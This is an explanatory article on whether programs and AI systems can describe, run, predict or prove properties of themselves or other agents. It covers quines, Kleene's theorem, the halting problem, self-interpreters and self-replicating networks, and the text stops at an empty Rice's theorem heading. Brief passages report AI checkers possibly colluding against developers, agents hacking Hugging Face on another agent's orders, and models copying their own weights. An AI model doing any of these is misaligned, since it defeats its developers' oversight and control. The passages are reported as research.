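# Can an AI system understand a description of itself or of another agent?

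## What does it mean for an AI to read a description of an agent?

An AI system is software, so one or more files determine how it computes. Another AI system can take those files as input, and so can the system itself if someone gives it a copy. The system reading them might then work out what the agent they describe will do next, establish that there are things it will never do, or judge whether to trust it. Logicians proved in the 1930s that some limits on this hold for every program. Other limits are practical, and researchers are still finding them by experimenting on language models.

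In this literature, an agent is any system that takes in information and chooses actions based on it, such as a trading bot or a language model that books flights. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes mutual access to source code as "an extreme scenario for two humans, but trivial for computer systems". An engineer can already give a theorem-proving program its own source code and ask it for proofs about that code.

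### Programs, networks and descriptions

A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer can follow mechanically. It takes an input, such as a number, a sentence or a day's prices, and produces an output. A program halts if it finishes, but some programs never do. Determining whether a program will halt is called the halting problem, and no program can solve it in every case. People write programs as source code, in a language such as Python. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes source code as a written specification of how a program will behave.

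Most of what makes a modern AI system work isn't source code in this sense. A neural network is a program that turns its input into numbers and puts them through layers of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. The numbers it multiplies by are called its weights, and a large language model has billions of them. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by making small adjustments until the network does well on a large set of examples. When the network processes an input, it also produces many intermediate numbers, called activations, which change with every input while the weights stay as training left them.

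A description of an agent is a finite text or list of numbers that specifies how the agent computes. Source code qualifies, and so do weights together with the code that runs them. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) also counts company bylaws and governmental constitutions, since these too commit an institution to act in certain ways and outsiders can read them.

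### A five-line trader

The agents in this field's theory papers are often tiny. The simplest one that Critch and colleagues use, CooperateBot, takes its opponent's source code as input, ignores it, and returns C for "cooperate". An agent of about the same size can decide on trades:

```
def trader(price, value, budget):
    if price <= budget and price < value:
        return "accept", budget - price
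    else:
        return "refuse", budget
```

The price is what a seller asks. The value comes from a catalogue of what goods are worth, and the budget is the money the trader has left. The trader returns its answer along with the remaining money, which becomes the budget for the next offer.

Suppose the trader starts with 100, and three sellers in turn offer goods with a catalogue value of 60. The first asks 30, and the trader accepts, leaving it with 70. The second asks 40, and the trader accepts again, leaving it with 30. The third asks 35, which is a better deal than the second, but the trader refuses because it can't afford it.

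### What each kind of description leaves out

The trader's source code is the five lines. They contain the whole rule but not the current budget, so someone who reads only the code cannot tell whether the trader will accept an offer at 35, though it would have accepted one at the start. Source code leaves out far more when the system is built around a neural network. The same short program that sets the order of the multiplications could run a network that trades or one that translates, depending only on the weights.

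Now suppose someone trains a small network on thousands of the trader's answers until it gives the same ones. Its weights, together with the short program that runs them, are also a description of the trader. But the weight file contains only numbers, with no variable called "budget" and no comparison between a price and a value, so a reader has to reconstruct the rule. The network may also answer differently from the trader on offers unlike any in its training, and nothing in the file shows where it does.

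A snapshot of the running state is whatever the agent holds in working memory at one moment. For the trader, it is the number 30. For a language model, it is the text so far and the activations the model has computed from it. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, defined such a snapshot exactly for machines that work on a paper tape divided into squares. A machine's "complete configuration" consists of all the symbols on the tape, the number of the square it is scanning, and its current internal condition. Without the rule, a snapshot is nearly useless, because a reader can't tell what the 30 stands for. Together, the rule, the snapshot and the next input determine the next step. (If the agent makes random choices, as language models usually do, its random numbers are needed too.) This is why Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded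 Agency*, specify that two robots run the same source code and have had the same experiences when they ask whether one should treat its decision as also determining the other's. Two copies of the trader that had made different purchases would answer the same seller differently.

A record of past behaviour, such as "accept, accept, refuse", is also on the list because it is often all that an outsider gets. Strictly, it isn't a description, because it doesn't fix how the agent computes. The trader's three answers fit the five lines above, but they would also fit a program that refuses every third offer. In Turing's paper, each description yields at most one sequence of outputs, but any such sequence has many descriptions, because adding idle lines to a machine's table of rules changes the description without changing the output. So even an endless record would not identify a unique program.

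It helps if the reader can ask questions. Duclaux and colleagues note that outsiders may be able to query a deployed model without access to its weights. A reader who picks the inputs can test the every-third-offer theory directly, but the outputs only add to the record of the agent's behavior.

None of these includes the agent's future inputs. A reader may have the trader's code and exact budget and still not know whether it will buy anything tomorrow, because that depends on what the sellers ask. A full description therefore lets the reader work out how the agent would respond to a given offer, and sometimes something that holds for every offer. This is much less than knowing what the agent will do, especially if it mostly reads web pages and other people's messages.

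### Running, predicting, proving, relying

The most direct use of a description is to run it. Following the trader's description line by line with a price of 35, a value of 60 and a budget of 30 gives the result "refuse". A universal interpreter is a program that can do this for any program: it takes the description and an input, and produces what that program would produce. Running gives certainty about one case at a time. Duclaux and colleagues even treat a successful simulation as a concrete proof of how the simulated program behaves. But a run takes about as much work as the agent itself would have done, often more, and a faithful run of an agent that never halts will never halt either. Two agents that each begin by simulating the other can also run forever. The trader avoids this problem because it has no loops and no opponents to simulate.

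A reader can predict what an agent will do without running its code by finding a shortcut. Anyone who knows that the trader has 30 left can tell that it will refuse a yacht at two million, without stepping through the code or asking what the yacht is worth. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) answers an objection about computationally demanding simulations by noting that a system that knows another's code can manipulate it and reason about it "without executing a single line of it". Unlike a run, a prediction can be wrong and still be useful. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses both perfect and imperfect predictors in its thought experiments. In one, a researcher uses a stock-trading agent's source code to predict whether it will pay after receiving a certain message, and the paper assumes for simplicity that the prediction is perfect. In another, programmers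 predict an agent's choice with 90 per cent accuracy.

Having the description doesn't guarantee that a shortcut exists, or that the reader will find it. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) gave an example earlier, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. A ball drops into a box, and a Rube Goldberg contraption inside sends it out through one of two chutes. A reasoner may know exactly which contraption is in the box and still not know where the ball will come out, because the contraption is too complicated to think through. Soares and Fallenstein call this logical uncertainty, where the reasoner has all the facts about the machine but doesn't know their consequences.

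Proving a property means establishing it beyond doubt, usually for a whole class of inputs. This takes a formal proof system, which is a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference exact enough for a program to check every step. The usual choice is Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about the whole numbers, because it can express claims about programs as claims about numbers. Critch and colleagues distinguish proof checking from proof search. A proof checker takes an agent's source code, a claim about the agent and a candidate proof, and returns true or false. A proof search supplies the checker with candidates. In their simplified version, it goes through strings of characters in alphabetical order up to a maximum length.

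One provable claim about the trader is that it never goes into debt if it starts with a budget of zero or more. Its budget changes only when it accepts an offer, and it accepts only if the price is no more than its budget, so a purchase never takes the budget below zero. This holds for any sequence of offers. Running the trader on offers one by one could not prove this, because there are infinitely many possible offers.

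A search can also miss a true claim because it stops too early. Critch and colleagues give the example of DefectBot, an agent whose entire code is an instruction to return D for "defect". An opponent that searches for a proof that DefectBot will defect finds none if it limits itself to ten characters, but succeeds on the same code with a limit of a billion.

The last task is to decide whether to rely on the agent, which requires more than a proof about the code. Suppose the trader's owner is about to hand it 100. It provably never overspends and never pays as much as the catalogue value. But the catalogue is an input, so a seller who can edit it could list an empty box at 100 and sell it to the trader for 99. The owner needs to know three things that aren't in the five lines of code: who controls the catalogue, whether the machine is running that code, and how much a bad day would cost.

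People also rely on agents that they can't predict at all. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a trading bot that outperforms a human trader, although even its creators can't say what makes it profitable. Firms that refuse to delegate to such systems lose out to firms that trust them on their track record alone. When an agent is smarter than whoever is judging it, anyone who relies on it may have to do so without predicting what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein argue in their 2014 agenda that a parent system can't check in advance what its successor would do in every scenario, because if it could, the successor would not be any smarter, so the parent has to reason about the successor in the abstract.

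### Where the question came from

The question goes back to Turing's 1936 paper. He reduced a computing machine to a table of rules, wrote the table as a string of letters, and turned the letters into digits, so that a whole number described each machine. The machine that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever has a 47-digit number. He then described a single universal machine that reads another machine's description from the start of its tape and prints the same sequence as that machine.

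Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, later considered cases where the reader of a description is an agent making a decision. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) asks us to imagine being an AI with access to its own source code S and a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data, and then to choose an output Y. He adds that "Run S" is no answer, because the problem is to decide what S should be. Demski and Garrabrant write both an agent and the universe around it as short programs that refer to each other. This work mostly assumes code that a reasoner can analyse line by line. Deployed language models are mostly weights, and it isn't obvious how much of the work applies to them.

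### Changing oneself, cooperating, auditing

Self-modification is one reason this question matters. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that a system can modify itself completely only if it can recover and change an adequate description of its own relevant structure. For a bare language model, that description must cover the weights and the mechanisms that execute them, though it need not copy every number. The paper finds no evidence that current models have this kind of access, but presents this as an assessment of today's architectures rather than a theorem. Access alone would not make the changes safe. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) thought existing verification techniques could show that a "smart" military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that an artificial general directing an entire war was a different problem altogether.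 A self-improving system faces a problem more like that of the general.

Reading each other can also help agents cooperate, because each can base its behavior on what it finds in the other. A programmer can write an agent that cooperates if it can verify that the other agent will too. A set of such programs is called a program equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only their own program. Developers often have one AI check another's work, and Duclaux and colleagues worry that the same mechanism may make it easier for the two to collude against the developers. The team's experiments use the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The more the programs could learn about each other, the more cooperation they could sustain. Real agents rarely have full access to each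 other, and may know little more than that they come from the same company or model family.

Auditing means that a person or another AI inspects an agent to find out whether it is fit to use or why it went wrong. Auditors currently rely heavily on records. Levine writes that current training methods produce systems whose thought processes even their engineers often cannot follow, except by reading the text a model emits while it reasons. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, pursuing a goal supplied by another agent rather than a human. The researchers who investigated relied on transcripts of the agents' written reasoning. Newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, so auditors have less written reasoning to inspect.

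## Can a program hold and use a complete description of itself?

According to an old argument, nothing can contain a complete description of itself. The American philosopher Josiah Royce gave the best-known version in 1899. Suppose someone draws a perfect map of England on a patch of ground in England. The map is now part of England, so it must include a smaller map of itself. That map must include a still smaller one, and so on, so the drawing could never be finished. If programs worked like this, a 1,000-character program would have to fit both a 1,000-character description of itself and the instructions that use it.

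Royce's map needs a separate mark for everything it shows. A program avoids this problem because it can store part of its text and a rule for computing the rest.

### A program that prints itself

Programmers call a program that prints its own source code a quine, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine. Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, give this one in Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s%%s)'
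print(s%s)
```

The first line stores a piece of text under the name `s`. The text is a template for the whole program, with a gap where the template itself belongs. In Python, `%r` marks the gap, `\n` stands for a line break and `%%` for a single per cent sign.

In the second line, `s%s` means "take the template `s` and fill its gap with `s`". Python inserts the filling as a programmer would type it, with quotation marks around it and the line break written as `\n`. The result consists of `s = ` from the template, the quoted template that fills the gap, and then a line break and `print(s%s)` from the template. This matches the program character for character, and `print` puts it on the screen.

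The template is 18 characters long and the program is 36. The template has a gap where Royce's map would need a smaller map, and the second line fills that gap by using the same 18 characters again.

A program can do other things with its text besides printing it. This one counts the characters:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(len(s%%s))'
print(len(s%s))
```

It prints 46, which is its own length. It could instead have passed its text to a proof checker. An ordinary program can also get its own text by opening its source file, but unlike these two programs, it then relies on the operating system.

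### Kleene's recursion theorem

The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the same trick works for any task. For any program T that takes a text and an input x, there is a program R that, given x, does what T does when given R's own text and x. In symbols, R(x) = T(R, x).

The proof needs one clerical tool, a program called Fill.

Fill takes the text of a two-input program p and some other text q, and produces the text of a new program, which is p with q already typed in as its first input. Fill only edits text and never runs any program, so it always finishes.

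1. Write a program D that takes a text q and an input x. D works out Fill(q, q), which is program q with its own text typed in, and then carries out T on that result and x.
2. D is an ordinary finite text, so Fill can type it into itself. Let R be Fill(D, D).
3. Run R on x. By the definition of Fill, this is the same as running D on the text of D and x.
4. By the definition of D, that means working out Fill(D, D) and carrying out T on it and x. But Fill(D, D) is R, so R(x) = T(R, x).

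R can be written without already having its text, because D refers only to T and Fill, which both existed before D. In the self-printing program, T is "print the text" and `s%s` corresponds to Fill(D, D). The method doesn't depend on Python. Chang and Lipson mention a loop of programs in 128 languages, in which each program prints the next and the last prints the first.

Zhang and colleagues state the theorem in another form. If f is a total program (one that halts with an answer on every input) that turns program texts into program texts, then some program behaves exactly like the program f turns it into. This follows from the first form if T applies f to the text and then runs the result on x, using a universal interpreter. Every automatic edit, however destructive, therefore leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged.

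T can also be "simulate this text for at most a thousand steps", which gives a program that simulates its own first steps. Without that limit, the program would start by simulating itself, the simulated copy would do the same, and none of them would get to anything else. So Royce's regress returns when a program tries to run its description to the end, which is one reason self-prediction is harder than self-description.

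### One blueprint, used twice

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann reached the same solution by starting from a question about biology. Machines seemed to make only things simpler than themselves, yet organisms have offspring as complex as they are. He imagined a machine floating among loose parts and asked how it could assemble a copy of itself.

His machine has a constructor that builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier that duplicates blueprints without interpreting them, and a controller. It also carries a blueprint of these three modules. As Zhang and colleagues describe the cycle, the controller first has the copier make two duplicates of the blueprint. The constructor then follows one of them to build a new set of modules. Finally, the controller attaches the other duplicate to the new machine and releases it.

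The copier gives the offspring its blueprint, so the blueprint doesn't need to include a description of itself, and it has none. If the constructor had to build the blueprint, the blueprint would need to contain its own plans and the regress would return. The design also allows for evolution. A copying error in the part of the blueprint that describes an extra module passes to all later generations, while an error in the constructor's part usually leaves the offspring sterile.

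### What a machine cannot hold

A program's text stays the same while it runs, but its state changes at every step, and the size of its memory limits how fully it can record that state. A machine with n bits of memory has 2^n possible states. Suppose it sets aside k of those bits to record its current state. The record can take only 2^k values, so if k is smaller than n, some states must share a record. For example, a three-bit machine has eight states, but a two-bit record can distinguish only four. If k equals n, the record fills the memory and leaves no room for anything else.

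This rules out a record that is complete whatever state the machine is in. A machine that uses only some of its states can hold a complete record. If the second half of a computer's n-bit memory always matches the first, only 2^(n/2) states ever occur, and either half identifies the whole. A quine has similar redundancy, since half its text determines the rest. A machine can also save a snapshot of the rest of its memory, but the snapshot may be out of date one step later.

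A machine is even less able to record every property of its state. The three-bit machine has eight states, but there are 2^8, or 256, possible yes-or-no properties of those states, so it has too few states to represent each property with a different one. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) uses a general version of this reasoning, which goes back to Georg Cantor, to argue that a system cannot express all its own properties.

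Breuer (1995) proved a corresponding result for physics in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*. An observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer, in either classical or quantum physics, and whether or not the system changes at random. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the reasoning. Whatever the observer learns must show up in the observer's own state. The whole system can vary in more ways than the observer can, so at least two states of the whole leave the observer in the same state, and the observer can't tell them apart.

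The result assumes that the observer is only part of the system and that what it knows at a given moment depends only on its own state at that moment. It also assumes that the rest of the system can vary while the observer's state stays the same, which isn't true of the mirrored memory. The result concerns only present states, so it doesn't rule out an accurate record of an earlier state.

Limits on what a system can know about itself don't stop another system from examining it. *Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2018) uses a diagonal argument to show that an observer can't perfectly check whether its own observations are perfect. A diagonal argument is a proof that constructs a case that does the opposite of whatever is said about it. A second observer could check the first, but couldn't perfectly check itself. This is fairly good news for AI systems, since an outside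 computer with enough memory can log every bit of an AI system's state.

In *The Measurement Problem Is the "Measurement" Problem*, Hansen and Wolf (2018) doubt some contradictions that physicists derive from self-measurement, because the derivations treat an observer's experience as symbols in a formal language. That objection has little force against the counting argument for computers, because a computer's records are already strings of bits.

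### Weights and the context window

A network's weights stay fixed after training, so they resemble a program's text more than its state. The immediate obstacle to a language model reading its own weights is their size. The model takes in text through its context window, which holds a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edits some of its own 27 billion weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 54 gigabytes. A token from a vocabulary of 65,536 can encode one 16-bit weight, so the full set would take at least 27 billion tokens, 27,000 times what a million-token window holds. Rounding each weight to four bits would still leave almost seven billion tokens.

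Small models have the same problem. The model in *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) has about 7.1 million weights and a 256-character window, which is nearly the same ratio. One of the tiny models in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) comes closer, with 10,761 weights and 2,049 positions.

This is a practical limit, and no theorem implies it. A model can read its weights in portions or analyse them with a tool. *Same Fix, Different Weights* loaded the small network's weights into a Python tool instead of pasting them into the prompt. Hintze points out that a language model can't normally read its own weights, but that an agent with access to the right files could copy them exactly without understanding any of the numbers.

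### Networks that output their own weights

Chang and Lipson tried to make a neural network output its own weights. It can't output them all at once, because a final layer with A inputs and B outputs has A × B weights, which is more than B whenever A is above one. So they had the network output one weight at a time, taking the weight's position as input and returning its value.

Their network had 20,100 trainable weights. Its answers were off by 0.067 on average before training and by 0.040 after ordinary training. Repeatedly replacing the weights with the network's own answers and then training a little more reduced the error to 0.0065. Without the extra training, the replacements quickly drove every weight to zero, leaving a network that copies itself perfectly but does nothing else.

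A version also trained to recognise handwritten digits reached 90.41 per cent accuracy, against 96.33 per cent for an identical network trained only on digits, and its copying got worse as training went on. Even the plain version relied on a fixed layer of random numbers, which it didn't have to reproduce, to turn each position into something it could process. Going by the reported sizes, that layer held about two million numbers, a hundred times as many as the network was copying.

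Small copying errors add up over generations. *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025) recounts that descendants of these networks eventually lost the ability to do their other task. In 2021, researchers made copying more stable by training networks so that a slightly damaged parent still produced a child close to the original. Pedersen and colleagues' own networks generate changes to themselves, but an outside program first makes an exact copy of the parent, and the changes are applied to that copy.

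A neural network can copy itself exactly if someone designs it by hand. In *Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks*, Norton (2026) built a network of 143 simple units that follows von Neumann's plan for a self-reproducing machine. The network reads a 3,150-bit description of itself twice, first to build its successor and then to copy the description. Every weight is correct in every generation, which Norton proved with a proof checker. The network runs inside a larger, fixed network that serves as its laws of physics.

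A network can also copy itself by outputting the code that trains it instead of its weights. Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, trained a network to do this, partly because earlier self-copying networks relied on training machinery they didn't reproduce. Hintze did the same with small language models. A 1,791-byte text is both the program that builds and trains a model with 1,185,409 weights and the data the model learns to repeat. Over three generations, 14, 15 and 14 out of 20 outputs were exact copies. Every error broke the program, as almost any change to the text does. The method doesn't scale easily, because a useful model must also pass on its knowledge. When Hintze used a model with 0.6 billion weights to teach its offspring, the offspring learned only part of that knowledge, and this took billions of tokens.

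A program can therefore get its own description easily, through 36 characters of code or by copying a file, but using the description is harder. In a small example, one of Hintze's self-copying texts carried 100 facts as comments, such as the capital of France. A model trained only to repeat the text reproduced all 100 lines, but it couldn't answer questions about any of the facts when Hintze asked them one at a time. Answering required separate training on each fact.

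## Can one interpreter run every program it is given?

Ordinary computers depend on Turing's idea of a universal interpreter, a single program that can run any other. The first computers had to be rewired for each new task. *Fundamentals of Computing* (Leonid Levin, 2020) recounts that von Neumann suggested using Turing's universal machine instead, so that an operator could change the task by changing the input.

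This generality has two costs. Some runs never end, and those that do end usually take longer than the original program would.

### One rule at a time

A universal interpreter stores the program's text, the program's current data, and a marker for the current place in the program. It repeatedly finds the rule for that place, applies it to the data, and moves the marker.

Take a program with two rules, much like the machine in Turing's paper that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. At place A, it writes 0, moves one square to the right and goes to B. At place B, it writes 1, moves one square to the right and goes to A. The interpreter's first three cycles look like this:

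| Cycle | Place | Rule it finds | Tape afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | write 0, move right, go to B | 0 |
| 2 | B | write 1, move right, go to A | 0 1 |
| 3 | A | write 0, move right, go to B | 0 1 0 |

The interpreter's own rules are the same whatever program it runs. A longer program only gives it a longer list to search. In Levin's single-tape version, the interpreter keeps the program's text beside the square it is working on and carries the text along as it moves.

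The two-rule program never halts, so the interpreter running it never halts either. Watching it for a million cycles shows only that the program runs for at least a million steps. It is easy to see from the two rules that this program will run forever, but no program can correctly judge, for every program, whether it halts.

### The diagonal argument

Suppose someone has written a program called Tester. It takes the text p of any program and an input x, and it always finishes with an answer about what p does on x. Anyone could then write another program, called Contrary, which works as follows:

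1. Take a text x.
2. Run Tester on the pair (x, x), to get an answer about what program x does when its input is its own text.
3. Do something that makes this answer false.

Contrary is a program, so it has a text, c. When Contrary runs on c, Tester gives an answer in step 2 about what Contrary does on c. In step 3, Contrary does something else. Tester is therefore wrong about this pair, whatever its answer was.

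The name comes from a table with a row for each program and a column for each text. The pairs (x, x) lie on the table's diagonal, and Contrary is built to differ from Tester's answer at each of them. The argument works only if Tester always answers, step 3 can always make the answer false, and Contrary is among the programs Tester is supposed to cover.

For the halting problem, Tester's answer is either "halts" or "never halts". Contrary goes into an endless loop if the answer is "halts" and stops at once if it is "never halts". So no program can answer correctly for every program and every input. The Open Logic Project, a free logic textbook, gives the same proof in a few lines. (Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly every other question about what programs do.)

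The theorem still allows a tester that is right about the five-line trader, every other program without loops, and many programs with them. It also allows one that sometimes answers "don't know". The theorem assumes unlimited memory. A real computer with n bits of memory and no new input must halt or repeat a state within 2^n steps, and if it repeats a state it will loop forever. A larger computer could therefore determine whether it halts by counting its steps. But this is impractical even for a machine with 306 bits of memory, which has 2^306 possible states. Levin calculates that the visible universe has fewer atoms than that.

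### Languages in which every program halts

Engineers could try to avoid the problem by using a language in which it is impossible to write a program that runs forever. System T, which the logician Kurt Gödel devised, is one. A System T program can repeat an operation only a number of times that is already settled when the repetition starts. In the words of the textbook chapter *System T of Higher-Order Recursion*, every program "comes equipped" with a proof that it terminates. The trader would fit easily into such a language. (A single pass through a neural network always finishes too, because it performs an amount of arithmetic fixed in advance.)

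The halting problem for System T is trivial, since the answer is always "halts". But System T can't express its own interpreter. Suppose it could, and call the interpreter U, so that U(p, x) is the output of program p on input x. Then the program D(x) = U(x, x) + 1 would also belong to System T. Let d be its text, and run D on d:

D(d) = U(d, d) + 1 = D(d) + 1

No number equals itself plus one, so U can't exist in System T. This is the diagonal argument again, with U as Tester and "add one" making the answer false. Ding and Zhang (2024) point out in *The Normalization Barrier Revisited* that the same proof covers any class of total programs that can express a step like "add one". *Instruction sequence processing operators* (2009) has a version for a language of very simple instructions, provided that one of them duplicates the input, which D needs because it uses x twice.

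Programmers can write both U and D in Python, for Python programs, without contradiction. When D runs on its own text, U starts running D on that text, which starts U again, and so on, so neither side of the equation gets a value. An interpreter for a general-purpose language therefore avoids the contradiction in the diagonal argument only because it sometimes fails to halt. A Python program can interpret every System T program and always halt, so a stronger language can provide the interpreter that System T lacks.

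### The F-omega exception

*Breaking Through the Normalization Barrier* (Brown and Palsberg, 2016) presents a self-interpreter for System F-omega, a language of total programs. Many people had taken the theorem to mean that no such language could interpret itself in any form.

F-omega has an elaborate type system. A type is a label such as "number" or "function from numbers to numbers", and before a program runs, a checker rejects it if its types don't fit together. In Brown and Palsberg's scheme, the type of a program's code depends on the type of the program itself. The expression U(x, x) uses x both as a program's code and as that program's input, and the type checker rules out the construction that the diagonal argument needs.

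Brown and Palsberg's result also depends on what counts as interpreting. Verkleij's *A study in meta* explains a very simple interpreter that they gave before their main one. To encode a program, they put a placeholder in front of every function call, which stops the program from running. To interpret the code, they fill the placeholders with a function that returns its input unchanged, which restores the original program, ready to run. This interpreter doesn't work through the program rule by rule. Brown and Palsberg's later paper, *Typed Self Evaluation via Intensional Type Functions* (2017), distinguishes a self-recogniser, which only recovers a program from its code, from a self-evaluator, which works out the program's result and produces a code for that result.

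In *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T*, the mathematician Andrej Bauer (2016) showed how permissive Brown and Palsberg's 2016 definition was. He built an interpreter for System T, in System T, that meets their conditions, and he thinks the same can be done in practically any total language that can encode numbers and pairs. He says that he abused the definition and that the F-omega interpreter has a good structure that his lacks. He also proved that a self-interpreter is impossible if the codes of all programs share one type, as when every code is a number. Verkleij extends this proof to a wider family of typed languages.

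Software normally arrives as plain text, so the interpreter has to check the types itself. Ding and Zhang consider such an interpreter, which returns an error message for a badly typed program. Assuming a helper function that joins a program's text to the text of its input, they show that F-omega can't express this interpreter either. An AI system that receives another agent as a file also has to check the types itself, so the F-omega exception doesn't help it.

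It helps to give the interpreter an extra number, called fuel, that limits how many steps it can take. The fuelled interpreter in *From F to DOT* (2015) returns "Done" with a result if it finishes and "Timeout" if the fuel runs out, so it always halts. In *A Fuelled Self-Reducer for System T via Primrose* (2024), Greg Brown presents a 336-kibibyte fuelled interpreter for System T, written in System T itself. He also proves that no System T program can read another program's text and always compute enough fuel for it to finish. If one could, combining it with the fuelled interpreter would produce the unlimited interpreter that Bauer had ruled out.

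### The cost in time

Each simulated step takes several real ones, because the interpreter has to find the rule, find the data and record the change. The number of real steps depends on how the machine reaches its memory. Turing's universal machine has one long tape, and Jones (2013) explains in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* that the machine may have to move from the program's text to the data and back for every simulated step. At worst, this multiplies the running time by the size of the whole data area.

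Levin's single-tape interpreter avoids those journeys by carrying the text along, but it pays for long programs. *Rationally presented metric spaces and complexity* (2025) describes a simple alternative that writes out all the simulated program's data again at every step. With several tapes, the slowdown is only logarithmic, as Zwirn and Delahaye (2011) note in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*. For a program of p = 1,000 symbols that runs for T = 1,000,000 steps and uses S = 10,000 memory cells, the costs are roughly as follows, leaving out constant factors:

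| Interpreter | Formula | Steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One tape, carrying the text along | p² × T | 1,000,000,000,000 |
| Writing out all the data at each step | T × (S + p) | 11,000,000,000 |
| Several tapes | T × log T | 20,000,000 |

The overhead can be even lower than the last figure. Jones reports that a program can translate another program once, in advance, into a form that runs at least as fast as the original, so the only overhead is the translation. An agent with good tools might therefore run another agent's code at close to full speed, but it would still need time for its own decision.

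### Reading an agent with the same budget

Suppose every agent gets a million steps per decision. One agent has to simulate another, using an interpreter that takes 20 steps for each simulated step. It also needs 100,000 steps to use what it learns. That leaves 900,000 steps for the simulation, enough to cover 45,000 of the other agent's steps, or 4.5 per cent of its full budget. If the other agent decides within those 45,000 steps, the first agent sees the decision. Otherwise it sees only the beginning of the other agent's deliberation.

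The reader would need 20.1 million steps to follow a full run. If the other agents also got 20.1 million steps, the reader would need 402.1 million. Perfect translation would remove the factor of 20, but the reader could still follow only 900,000 of the other agent's million steps.

A cleverer method than simulation may work on particular agents, but no fast method works on all of them. For any prediction method that always finishes within 45,000 steps, there is an agent with a million steps that it predicts incorrectly. This agent gets its own text by Kleene's recursion theorem, spends 900,000 steps running the method on itself, and does the opposite of what the method predicts. The argument applies however the method works, but it requires the agent to have enough extra time to run the method, so it doesn't rule out a predictor that uses the full million steps.

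The time hierarchy theorem, due to Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, generalizes this argument. It concerns how the number of steps grows with the input length n. Raising a time limit by slightly more than a logarithmic factor allows programs to solve some problems that no program could solve within the old limit. In Zwirn and Delahaye's example, some problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in any fixed multiple of n².

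The proof gives Contrary a clock. On input x, Contrary runs program x on x until the time limit and then gives the opposite answer. The clock guarantees that Contrary halts, and the extra logarithmic factor allows for the extra time that interpretation takes. Some programs are slower to interpret than others, so on a short input the clock may run out before the simulated program has answered. The usual fix is to pad the input with meaningless symbols until the limit is long enough. *A negative answer to the final question in "Les petits cailloux"* (2026) uses this padding to prove that more problems can be solved in exponential time than in polynomial time, even on machines whose basic operations may be impossible for any ordinary computer.

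Zwirn and Delahaye show that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor of about log² n, so there is no general shortcut from a program's description to its output. The theorem is about how running time grows as inputs get longer, and it doesn't mean that any particular agent is hard to predict. For a single case, as they point out, the fastest program is always one that prints the stored answer.

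Memory is a looser constraint. According to *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (2025), a recent result showed that a machine can reproduce any computation of T steps using only about √(T log T) cells of memory, though this doesn't save time. A million steps would need roughly 4,500 cells, again leaving out constant factors.

### When two agents simulate each other

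Suppose agents A and B each run the other to the end before choosing. If A finishes, its run contains a complete run of B plus at least one step to choose, so A takes more steps than B. But B's run also contains a complete run of A, so B takes more steps than A. These can't both be true, so neither agent ever finishes, however fast the hardware is.

A single program that runs itself to the end has the same problem. Jones constructs such a program by applying Kleene's theorem to the universal interpreter. The theorem guarantees only that the program's output equals its own output, which is true of any program, so it doesn't determine what the output should be.

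A time limit ends the regress, but it may not leave either agent any wiser. With the budgets above, A can simulate 45,000 steps of B. If B spends all of those on simulating A, they cover 2,250 steps, and the levels below get 112, then 5, then less than one. None of the simulated agents reaches a decision. When A's clock runs out, A has to fall back on some default that doesn't depend on what B would have done. (Agents can do better by stopping their simulations at random, which sometimes lets the innermost one return an answer.)

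Nested interpretation is slow even when it terminates. Jones recounts an experiment in which a program for computing factorials called itself through an interpreter, so the interpreter interpreted itself n levels deep. The running time grew exponentially with n instead of linearly. The researchers restored linear time by having the outermost interpreter handle all the inner calls directly, though every program then ran under an interpreter.

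An agent with a limited budget can thus run much weaker agents in full, but it can run its equals only in part, unless they finish early. It can learn more about an exact copy of itself, because it can recognize the copy by comparing texts. Jones gives a program, built with Kleene's theorem, that outputs 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. Comparing two texts takes far less work than running a long deliberation. If two copies make no random choices and each receives the other's text, they have the same input and must reach the same decision. Each can therefore know that their choices will match before either has chosen. But if someone adds a line that does nothing to one of the copies, the texts no longer match, even though the two programs still behave identically.

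## What can be learned about a program from its code?

Running an agent's code shows what it does on one input. Someone deciding whether to deploy the agent usually wants to know something about its behavior on every input, such as that it will never send anyone the password to a bank account. For the five-line trader, a fact like this takes a few lines to prove. But in 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no single method can settle such questions for all programs.

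### Rice's theorem

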